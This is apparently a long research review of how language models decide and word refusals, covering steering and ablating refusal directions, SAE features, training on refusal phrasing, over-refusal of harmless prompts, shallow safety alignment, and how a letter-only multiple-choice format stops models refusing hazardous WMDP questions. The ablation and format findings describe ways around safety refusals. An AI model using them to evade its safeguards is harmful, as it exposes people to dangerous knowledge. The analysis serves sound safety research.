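Joad and colleagues tested the 11 directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. They counted refusals with WildGuard, a trained classifier that matched the human label on 96% of the responses that three people had labeled the same way.

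Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of both kinds of prompt. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly for most directions. This doesn't show that the directions are equivalent, because refusal rates will be similar whenever a model refuses nearly everything, whatever is causing the refusals. The researchers had looked for steering strengths that produced at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts, which made high rates more likely.

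The appendix gives results for Gemma at lower strengths. The table shows the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Steering strength | Seven directions from sets about harm | Four other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 96–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At strengths of 30 and 60, the two ranges don't overlap, so the choice of direction affects whether the model refuses. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the near-identical rates are characteristic of high strengths.

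One shared control could still explain these results if some directions affect it more efficiently than others. Adding $\alpha u$ to an activation also moves it by $\alpha \cos(u, v)$ along a second direction $v$. If the cosine is 0.5, steering along $u$ needs twice the strength of steering along $v$ to move the activation equally far along $v$. The four less effective directions have cosines of 0.40 to 0.57 with the direction for help with crimes, and they seem to need about twice the strength. This would also explain why the directions for incomplete requests and XSTest both cause refusals in Gemma despite being almost perpendicular to each other, since each points partly along the crime direction.

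A stricter test would check whether every direction gives the same balance between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. The Gemma results can't show this because the model already refused at least 89% of harmful prompts at the lowest steering strength. At that strength, it also refused less than the 50% of harmless prompts expected without steering, which suggests that this test used different prompts. Llama's refusal rates started well below 100%, but they don't match the reported accuracy figures. For the unsteered model, the reported accuracy is 71%, while the refusal rates imply 59%.

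Qwen is a clear exception to the idea of a shared control. Steering it along the direction for incomplete requests barely changed its refusal rates, which ended at 50% and 47%. In a separate test on 25 harmful prompts that Qwen normally refuses, steering along the same direction made it stop refusing 60% of them.

### How the stated reason changes

Steering also changed the content of the refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand. When steered along the direction for unqualified advice, it replied that theft is illegal and that it was not a lawyer. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world.

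Those are single examples. For a more systematic test, Joad and colleagues generated replies for each direction to 25 harmful prompts that are normally refused. A language model then sorted the replies into five categories: inability, safety or ethics, an unclear request, no reason given, and no refusal. The table shows the most common category for each direction and its share of the replies.

| Source of the direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
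|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Unsupported requests | Inability, 100% | Unclear, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| No definite answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear, 76% | Unclear, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Seven sets about harm | Safety, 56–100% | Safety, 68–92% | Safety, 96–100% |

In Gemma, the reason given for refusing closely matches the source of the direction. In Llama, the match is poor except for incomplete requests and the sets about harm. The test covers only part of style, because it classifies the reason but not tone, apology or length. It also can't distinguish the seven harm-related directions from one another. The researchers' comparison with human labels checked whether a response was a refusal, not which reason it gave.

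Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions reflect the topics of the prompts. They took the 32 prompts used to build a direction and rewrote them to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, then rebuilt the direction and steered Gemma with it. Rewriting safety prompts as requests for something the model can't do raised the number of replies citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the number of replies giving the intended reason by between −3 and +7, which could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewrites supports this strongly.

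A change in the reason given for refusing may also involve more than style. A model that refuses a plain question about theft on the grounds that it doesn't understand it may be representing the request differently. Gemma seemed to do this when researchers added a feature for infectious disease and its refusal cited a dangerous pathogen. In that case, steering has changed what the model recognises, which leads to the new reason.

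### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues looked for SAE features associated with each kind of refusal. They scored feature $j$ by how much more often it was active on refused prompts than on answered ones:

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered}),$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of prompts on which the feature is active just before the reply. A feature active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. The score ignores how strongly the feature is active, and a high score doesn't show that the feature causes refusal. The researchers therefore averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features for each set and steered with the result.

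These experiments are a better test of the shared trade-off because Gemma started out refusing about half of the harmful prompts and about half of the harmless ones. At a middle strength, features from the set on inappropriate topics raised refusals of harmful prompts to 77% and left refusals of harmless ones at 49%. With features from the set on unsupported requests, Gemma refused 58% of harmful prompts and 56% of harmless ones. These two sets are among the most different of the 11, so the comparison exaggerates the typical gap between sets. Still, some features seem to make the model refuse more selectively than others, which is a difference in the decision and not just the wording.

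Joad and colleagues propose that refusals share a core of features and that a "tail" of more specialised ones gives each kind its style or subject. For each of 11 sets, they listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 16,384 features in a layer. They report that between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. But in their pairwise comparisons, the least similar pair in each layer shares only 731 to 787 features. If both results use the same lists, the higher counts can't be right, because any feature on all 11 lists must also be shared by every pair.

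The overlap is still large, but it may be only weak evidence about refusal. A list of 1,000 features is much longer than the set of ten used for steering, so it may include many that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

The evidence that the tail controls style is also weak. GPT-4 labelled the features from example prompts, and its labels for specialised features include "Scenic and portrait drawing" and "Time-bound stock-pick advice", which describe subjects of requests rather than ways of refusing. It gave one shared feature a label about malware when the examples were about crime, and one about transcribing media when the examples were unsupported requests. The steering experiments used the ten features together, so they don't show whether changing a tail feature alone would alter the wording without changing the decision.

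### Removing a direction is harder than adding one

In most cases, ablating a direction didn't stop refusals, although we might expect it to if every direction operated the same control. The table shows how many normally refused prompts the models stopped refusing when Joad and colleagues ablated different directions.

| Direction ablated | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one of the 11 sets (range) | 0–14% | 14–40% | 1–92% |
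| From three prompts in each set (average of five samples) | 45.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| From short questions with blunt refusals across the sets (average of five samples) | 78.9% | 65.5% | 51.4% |
| From a filtered sample of WildGuardMix alone | 75.8% | 60.5% | 87.1% |

The paper's main text reports 81.1% for Gemma, 69.5% for Llama and 87.1% for Qwen, and attributes all three to a direction built from an even mix of prompts from the 11 sets. According to the appendix, the Gemma and Llama figures come from the best of five samples of short questions with blunt refusals, and the Qwen figure comes from a single benchmark, WildGuardMix. Evenly mixed directions did much worse on average, and in Qwen their effect ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts were sampled. Mixing sources can help, but the choice of prompts matters at least as much.

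Poor results from ablating one direction are compatible with a shared control. Suppose refusal depends on an activation's extent $a$ along a direction $w$, and someone ablates a direction $u$ whose cosine with $w$ is $c$. If the activation has no other component along $u$, what remains along $w$ is

$$a - c\,(c\,a) = (1-c^2)\,a.$$

If the ablated direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction that carries the signal, 75% of the signal survives. When adding a direction, doubling the strength can make up for a poor match, but ablation has no strength to increase.

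But this can't explain everything. In Gemma, ablating the direction from the researchers' own WildGuardMix set changed only 1.8% of refusals, while ablating the one from the filtered WildGuardMix sample changed 75.8%. Both directions came from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the same benchmark. The selection methods differed mainly in that one used Gemma's own refusals and the other used the benchmark's refusal labels. Such a large gap in results makes it risky to treat failed ablations as evidence of separate mechanisms.

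The more effective direction also affects some kinds of refusal more than others. Ablating it in Gemma removed 96% of refusals in the sets about harm but only 25% in the other four. The corresponding figures were 92% and 76% in Qwen, and 65% and 53% in Llama. So at least in Gemma, refusals of unclear or unsupported requests depend heavily on something other than the direction behind safety refusals. A single control over all refusals can't easily explain this difference in whether the model refuses.

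### Training on the same decision in different words

Steering pushes a model into unusual states, so it can't show how style and policy relate in normal use. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim studied the question through training. They kept the decision in the training examples the same and changed only its wording.

Researchers separated the refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", from the reason in 256 responses to unsafe requests. They then trained four base models on different versions of these responses, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. A reason-only response to a question about blowing up a house might be that doing so is illegal and dangerous, which still declines the request without using the words "I can't".

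The researchers then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows the share of these questions that each model answered.

| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement only | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Statement, then reason | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| One of 15 varied statements, then reason | 55% | 63% | 48% | 55% |
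| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 45% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Reason only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |

An automated judge read each response in full and counted as refusals any answers that seemed helpful but withheld the information. Its labels agreed closely with human readers' labels on 550 responses. The results therefore measure the policy decision and show that the wording of refusals in training can change which harmless requests a model later refuses. Models trained on reasons alone still answered at most 6% of the prompts in each of two benchmarks of harmful requests.

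Kim and Kim attribute much of the over-refusal to fixed phrases that become associated with superficial cues. Adding "Thank you for asking!", which contains no hint of refusal, reduced helpful answers in all four models. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of a fixed one helped in three models but not in Gemma. Mistral also answered 9–10% of harmful requests, up from 0–1%, so part of its gain may come from becoming more compliant in general.

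To test the link to particular words, the researchers added a refusal statement only to training responses about requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions containing it that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the share for "kill" fell only from 82% to 80%. The effect was less specific for "money". The share of "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when the statements accompanied that word, but it also fell to 42% when they accompanied any of the other four words.

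A simpler reason why training on explanations works better may be that an explanation has to fit the request it answers, whereas "I can't help with that" fits any request. To refuse the balloon question with a reason, a model would have to make an implausible claim about the dangers of balloons. In support of this, explanations that named the requested action led to fewer false refusals than generic ones in all four models. Length doesn't explain the advantage over refusal statements, since one-sentence explanations about as long as those statements worked nearly as well as full ones.

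These experiments show that style and policy can affect each other during training, even if steering can later change a stated reason without changing the decision. They don't show which internal features changed.

### Decision and wording in 16 models

The coding scheme from Li and colleagues makes it possible to compare decisions and wording in ordinary responses. It has three layers:

- **Action:** the policy decision (full, partial or no compliance).
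- **Reason:** whether a refusal cites ethics, the model's own rules or a lack of ability, or gives no reason.
- **Expression:** whether the refusal is explicit or implied, and whether it includes any of 11 additions, such as an apology, sympathy, criticism of the request or an alternative.

Only refusals are coded for reason and expression. Across the 16 models, 70% of refusals cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. The models offered other help in 55% of refusals and provided an alternative in 39%.

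Comparing individual models shows how far whether a model refuses can vary separately from how it refuses. The last three columns of the table are shares of each model's refusals.

| Model | Requests refused | Apology | No reason | Criticism of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 94% | 92% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.5% | 0% | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 4% | 9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 0% | 77% | 11% |
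| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.0% | 0% | 68% | 10% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost the same share of harmful requests, but in completely different styles. The two Llama models refused in very similar styles, but the smaller one refused considerably more often. A model's refusal style is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses. However, two models with the same overall rate may refuse different requests, and all these models differ in many ways besides refusal style.

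Turning on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B hardly changed the share of requests it refused (63% to 61.5%). But refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9%, and refusals that recommended a morally better course of action rose from 48% to 61%. The other three models that Li and colleagues tested with and without reasoning showed no consistent change in style.

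## How much of the decision lies in the first words of the response?

### What safety training changes

Safety training can make a model refuse harmful requests while changing little beyond the first few tokens of its replies. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found this by comparing the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

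The researchers then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with openers like these. The table shows the share of replies that an automated judge classified as harmful.

| Forced opener | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

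Starting the response with "I apologize" prevented most of the harmful replies, and adding "but I cannot" prevented most of the rest. But the judge checked for harmful content, so a base model that rambled harmlessly after "I apologize" would also have counted as safe.

Qi and colleagues also compared what each chat model and its base model predicted at every position of a harmful answer. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

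$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. In the middle of a harmful answer, the chat models predicted nearly the same text as models without safety training.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this by what the base model can already do. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, each training step raises the score $z_y$ of the correct next token $y$ in proportion to

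$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y).$$

If a base model gives "I cannot" a 1% chance of opening the reply, the training push toward it, which is one minus that probability, is 0.99. If the model gives "request" a 95% chance after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is only 0.05. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts most of the rest, so there is little left to learn.

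Their measurements partly support this. They used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. But their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, and they consider values around 0.5 already high for ordinary language. At 0.5, training still pushes on a token with half its maximum strength. The theory explains why training acts most strongly on the opening, but not why it would leave later tokens almost unchanged.

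Other training methods affect more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that the trained models differ greatly from the base model throughout the response. The concentration on the opening therefore seems to come from how developers usually train models.

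### Changing only the first token

If the opening mostly determines whether a trained model refuses, changing the opening should change that decision. Kazei tests this, though with factual questions that a model can't answer instead of harmful requests. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, got 402 wrong and refused 147. All the refusals concerned events after the model's supposed knowledge cutoff, and nearly all began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

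Kazei trained a probe to tell upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and it outperformed classifiers that saw only the question. The probe's direction was closely tied to the first words of the response. When the output layer converted the direction into token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", some of them in Chinese.

The main experiment pushed the model's activations along this direction once, at the last token of the prompt. The questions were 30 that Qwen had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. The table gives the strength of the push as a multiple of the average length of the activation vector. Negative values are pushes away from refusal.

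| Original outcome | New outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Refusal opener | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| | Refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Refusal opener | 0% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Wrong answer | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Refusal opener | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
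| | Correct answer | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

Pushing Qwen along the direction at a strength of 0.9 made nearly all its replies to questions it had got wrong open like refusals, but only 30% ended up as refusals. For example, Qwen originally named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*, and after the push it began "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director. Qwen also still gave about half of its correct answers after opening like a refusal. Kazei concludes that the direction controls the opening, while whether the model has the fact helps determine what follows.

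As a control, Kazei left the activations unchanged and made the reply start with "As". This produced refusals on 37% of the wrongly answered questions, close to the 30% from steering. Starting the reply with "No" produced refusals on 27%, and two of those 30 replies became correct.

The similar rates are weak evidence that the direction affects only the opening, because the design of the experiment almost guarantees them. Kazei added the push after the last of Qwen's 28 layers, where the vector goes straight to the output. Computation at later tokens can use what the layers computed at earlier positions, but not this final vector, so the push could affect the rest of the reply only by changing the first token. Since the model always chose its most likely token, a push that produced "As" would lead to the same reply as forcing "As". The small difference in refusal rates probably comes from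 replies in which the push produced another opener, such as "There".

The experiment therefore measures how much one token can do. It doesn't show that the direction would affect only the opener if someone added it at an earlier layer or throughout the reply. Kazei leaves both tests for future work. *ALTSTEER* does steer throughout the reply, with a push towards refusal that fades while a push towards constructive alternatives grows. At token $i$ of a maximum of $T$, their strengths are

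$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_{\text{alt}}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right).$$

A quarter of the way through, the push towards refusal has fallen to half its starting strength, and the other push has risen to one and a half times its starting strength. This method assumes that the opening and the continuation can be steered separately, which a single push after the last layer can't test.

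### Why removing an opener does more than adding one

Pushing away from refusal had a much larger effect. Refusals fell to 40% of the originally refused questions at −0.3 and to 17% at −1.2. Most of the new answers were wrong, so preventing refusals didn't reveal hidden knowledge. In one case, Qwen had originally replied that there was no official announcement about the winner of the 2024 Golden Lion, but after the push it began describing the film festival.

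These pushes also act only through the first token, so they show that one token can matter a great deal. For most of these questions, Qwen refused only if it began in its usual way, but beginning that way was not enough to make it refuse other questions.

The same kind of opener led to different results on different questions, which is the clearest evidence that the decision does not lie entirely in the first token. When Qwen opened with refusal wording, it refused all 30 of the questions it had originally refused, about 30% of those it had answered incorrectly, and at most 14% of those it had answered correctly. The activations computed from the question remain available as the model writes, so they can still influence whether it answers or refuses.

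The choice of opening words may also explain why Qi and colleagues got much larger effects. A reply that starts with "As" can still go either way, since "As of 2024" can introduce a fact as easily as a refusal, but a reply that starts with "I apologize, but I cannot" is unlikely to become an answer. Forcing Qwen to begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023, I do not know" would be a fairer comparison, and would also show how many tokens it takes to settle the rest of the reply.

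The controls support the results for smaller pushes more than those for the largest ones. Kazei tried three random directions and a probe trained on shuffled labels. With a push of −0.3, Qwen still refused at least 29 of the 30 questions under every control. At −1.2, one random direction turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, so a large push can prevent refusals even in a random direction. With only 30 questions, a measured refusal rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 50%.

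### What counted as a refusal

The labels add another uncertainty, because Qwen judged its own replies as correct, wrong or refusals. One reply that it counted as a refusal began, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury". That is false, and a user would probably take it as an answer. Another reply that it counted as a refusal said that, as of Qwen's knowledge cutoff, there was no 2025 film called *Mickey 17*. But a third reply said there was no Ridley Scott sequel to *Gladiator*, without mentioning a date, and Qwen labelled it as wrong.

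The judge may therefore have relied partly on the opener to identify refusals. That would exaggerate the connection between openers and refusals, particularly in the experiments that removed openers. Google's Deep Research tool, which could search the web, regraded all the original replies and labelled 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. A Claude model regraded 60 of the steered replies without access to Qwen's labels and agreed on 85% of them. Where the two disagreed, Claude didn't consistently label more or fewer replies as refusals, but agreement between two models doesn't establish whether "there is no such film" is a refusal.

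### One feature for "As" and another for "Sorry"

Kazei also used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features to see what made up the refusal direction. Feature 2191, whose direction favours "as", was active in all of the refusals and in 49% of the wrong answers. Steering along this feature's direction at about half the average vector length changed the first token to a refusal opener on all 30 wrongly answered questions in one sample. In another sample of 201, the same strength produced a refusal opener every time, compared with 45% of the time for the probe direction.

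But the full replies were no more likely to be refusals. The feature produced refusals on 30% of the questions at this strength and 27% at twice the strength. It produces the opener efficiently, but it can affect the decision only as much as the opener can.

The feature and the probe direction are 81° apart, so two very different directions can lead to the same first word. Kazei also optimised a direction solely to raise the probability of refusal openers. The result was much closer to feature 2191 than to the probe direction, and needed an even smaller push. Another probe, trained on the activations just before the final rescaling step, identified refusals as accurately as the original. But its direction changed the first token on only 41% of the 201 questions, compared with 92% for the original at the same strength, so a direction's accuracy at predicting refusals is a poor guide to how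 well it controls the opener.

Feature 14034 raises the scores of words such as "Sorry" and "Oops". It was active in 97% of refusals, yet Qwen's refusals never contained those words. At this point in the network, features affect the reply only by changing the scores of possible next tokens, so an apology feature can be active while "As" still gets the highest score. A feature for official-sounding words such as "hereby" and "respectfully" followed the same pattern.

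Competition from "As" may not fully explain the missing apologies. When Kazei pushed along the apology feature's direction, none of 60 replies began with "Sorry" or "Oops". At the higher strength, 13 of 30 began with "There", Qwen's second most common refusal opener. Eight of the 60 replies became refusals, all beginning with "There". The feature can therefore contribute to refusal, but the name "apology feature" doesn't describe what it did.

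The sparse autoencoder may be part of the problem. It was trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, but the experiments used the instruction-tuned version. On average, its features accounted for only half of the variation in the activations. The test of feature 2191 is convincing because it changed the output directly, but a different autoencoder might divide the other features differently.

### Gemma and Llama

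Kazei repeated the steering experiment on Gemma 2 2B, and at one strength 87% of the model's wrong answers became refusals. This seems to contradict the result for Qwen, but the push was about six times the average length of the activation vector. At this size, pushing in the opposite direction also turned 40% of the wrong answers into refusals, and some replies began with garbled words in Cyrillic script or in French. Damage from such a large push probably accounts for some of the 87%.

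At more ordinary strengths of 0.31 and 0.92, the push produced refusals on 30% and 40% of the questions, compared with 3 to 20% for two random directions. These rates are closer to Qwen's, but they come from a different kind of intervention. Kazei steered Gemma at layer 19, and the later layers still processed the result. Later tokens could also attend to the changed activations, so the push could influence the whole reply as well as its first token. Forcing openers on Gemma without steering would show how much of the effect depends on the first token.

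Removing the openers had much less effect in Gemma than in Qwen. Ordinary pushes away from refusal left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. A much larger push removed every opener on the list, and the judge still labelled 93% of the replies as refusals, but the text was garbled, which makes this result hard to interpret. Even without steering, only 53% of Gemma's refusals began with a listed opener, so Gemma evidently has other ways to begin a refusal.

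Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. The other 12 replies opened like refusals but went on to answer. A typical reply began "I'm not aware of" and later continued "However, I can tell you that". The opener in these replies did not match the decision, even without any intervention on the model. The steering experiment on Llama is less useful, since it used pushes up to eight times the average vector length, and pushes in opposite directions had similar effects on the replies.

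None of these experiments tested whether refusals of harmful requests work in the same way. Two papers give some reason to expect a connection. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, adding the direction for either knowledge-based or safety-based refusals generally made models refuse more prompts they would otherwise answer, although the effect varied considerably between model families. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used both addition and subtraction of directions, and reports that those for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety are partly shared. Even with a shared direction, the opener could play a different role in safety refusals, because they often open with an apology that is harder to follow with an answer.

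### How ordinary refusals begin

The best data on how safety refusals open come from Howard and colleagues, who studied 8,512 refusals by seven models. Only 31, or 0.36%, opened as if complying and declined later. In 29 of these, the model declined before providing any of what the user had asked for, usually just after offering to help. The decline began a median of 22 tokens into the reply, and within 64 tokens in 30 of the 31 cases. All but one of the 31 came from two small Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

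The replies were at most 128 tokens long, so the count would miss a model that complied for several paragraphs and then stopped. Within that limit, models rarely begin to comply and then change course. A decision made before the first token would produce the same pattern, so the count doesn't show that the opener causes the refusal.

Howard and colleagues argue that the decision to refuse comes before the wording of the refusal. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model would refuse. In all seven models, it scored a random refused prompt above a random answered one more than 99% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, 87 of 91 refusals on one benchmark began "I'm sorry, but I". When the researchers converted the activations at each layer into token scores, "sorry" first had the highest score at layer 22 or 23 of 28.

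The classifier makes its prediction before the model writes anything, but the comparison doesn't show that the decision forms in an earlier layer than the wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier also used activations from around layer 22. It could be detecting a decision to refuse or just the beginnings of "I'm sorry".

Changing the *temperature* helps separate the two. Every token's score is divided by the temperature before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the earlier example with "I", "Look" and "B", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities from about 71%, 26% and 3.5% to about 55%, 33% and 12%, so less likely openers appear more often. Howard and colleagues sampled 10,190 replies at each temperature from Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests that it refuses when it always picks the most likely token.

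| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a known opener | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal with another opening | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Not a refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Refusals with a known opener fell by 25 percentage points, but refusals as a whole fell by only about three. When the usual opener didn't appear, Qwen generally refused in other words, such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice". A panel of three classifiers judged the complete replies, so a reply didn't count as compliance just because it lacked the familiar phrases.

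This is good evidence that the decision doesn't depend on one particular opener. It is weaker evidence that openings in general don't matter, because many of the alternative openers also lead naturally to a refusal. In Kazei's experiments, by contrast, the push away from refusal often led to an opening that Qwen continued as an answer.

The same study suggests that a late feature associated with refusal partly tracks wording. At a temperature of 2, the feature was active at 56% of the first four positions when Qwen repeated its usual opening, but at 26% when Qwen used a different known refusal opener. A researcher who used the feature to detect refusal could therefore mistake a change of wording for a weaker tendency to refuse.

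### When the decision can still change later

A model can still represent the request or its own answer as harmful well after it has begun to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserted, partway through a response, the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn. The harmfulness signal at these markers became clearer as harmful responses grew longer, and it was much stronger there than at the words the model had just written. The signal can be read, but that doesn't show that the model would use it to stop without the inserted markers.

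In reasoning models, the first token can reveal very little about whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) compares harmful requests that such models eventually refused with ones they answered. In both groups, the final layers favoured words such as "Okay" and suppressed refusal words such as "Sorry". But the first token begins the written reasoning, and the final answer has its own first words. *Beyond a Single Direction* found that the reasoning can help to maintain a refusal before that answer begins.

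*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score across the reasoning text. In models that did badly on safety tests, the score dropped sharply as the reasoning ended. In better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, it fell little or rose. So when a model reasons first, the decision may be easier to find in the tokens just before the final answer than in the first token of the whole response.

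## Why can a required answer format stop a model from refusing?

When a model may reply only with a letter, its first token is the whole reply, so it cannot begin with the usual opening of a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues compared how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B handle WMDP's questions on hazardous knowledge in multiple-choice and open form. They argue that choosing a letter suppresses the internal process that would otherwise produce a refusal. Their results clearly show that the models refuse less when they must answer with a letter, but the evidence for how this happens inside the network is weaker.

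### Refused as an open question, answered with a letter

WMDP has 3,668 questions with four options each. The researchers first asked every question with its options and an instruction to answer with only a letter. They then removed the options, sampled 10 open replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, and counted refusals by checking the replies against a list of phrases.

Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%. When the questions came with four lettered options, the most likely first token was nearly always one of the letters, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended replies. Llama's accuracy on those questions was about the same as on questions it never refused. If it had been picking wrong letters as a way of refusing, its accuracy should have been lower on the questions it usually refused.

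A correct letter gives the user what they asked for, so the format changes the policy decision as well as the wording. But a multiple-choice request is less dangerous than an open-ended one, because the user has to supply the options and the letter adds at most two bits of information, while an open answer can explain a whole method. A correct letter also doesn't prove that the model could have produced the answer without the options. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites research in which models often answered by ruling out the worst options, and other work in which the options revealed a lot.

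### The instruction has more effect than the options

The main comparison changed several things at once. The open questions had no options, no letter-only instruction and a different system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). To find out which change mattered, Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly with options. They tested five prompt versions that all included the options. One added nothing else, two added a sentence saying the question was multiple-choice, and two added both that sentence and the instruction to give only a letter. The additions went in either the system prompt or the user's message.

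The researchers measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I". This is a good proxy for refusal in Llama's open-ended replies, where 99.5% of refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of other replies, but they didn't check it on multiple-choice questions. Without the letter-only instruction, the probability of starting with "I" was around 50%, or between 34% and 52% when the prompt explained that the question was multiple-choice. With the instruction, it fell to about 5%, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 75%. The instruction's position and exact wording made little difference.

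So the options alone don't stop Llama from refusing. Most of the effect comes from the instruction to reply with a letter and nothing else, perhaps because the model can't follow it and also refuse in words. In this experiment, the model usually followed the format instead of refusing.

A required format doesn't always stop a model from refusing. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to take the perspective of a particular kind of person and classify harmless texts, for example by how offensive they were. About a third of the prompts left the form of the reply open, and the rest demanded a label. Models refused more often when the form was open. But Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts overall, so even if it refused every open one, it must have refused at least about 81% of those that demanded a label. Several newer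 models almost never refused these tasks in any format.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

To find out when a model settles on a letter, Epifantsev and colleagues used the *tuned lens*, which turns the activations at any layer into a prediction of the next token. Weng and colleagues measured refusal evidence with a simpler method, the *logit lens*, which sends an intermediate vector straight to the output layer. The logit lens can mislead because different layers may represent the same information differently. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tried it on two models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In more than half the layers, its top prediction was often the most recent input token.

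The tuned lens first translates the vector into the form that the output layer expects. For each layer $\ell$ it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and predicts token $y$ with probability

$$p^{(\ell)}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)_y,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream vector, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the model's final rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token its score. Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to make the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction as small as possible.

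The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it indicates what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing at that layer. Barez and colleagues point to evidence that the lens skips intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does.

### A quick letter and a slow refusal

In Llama, the lens's probability for the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 of 32. It rose in the same way whether or not Llama refused the question in open form. On open questions, the probability of "I" grew gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and grew more for questions Llama usually refused.

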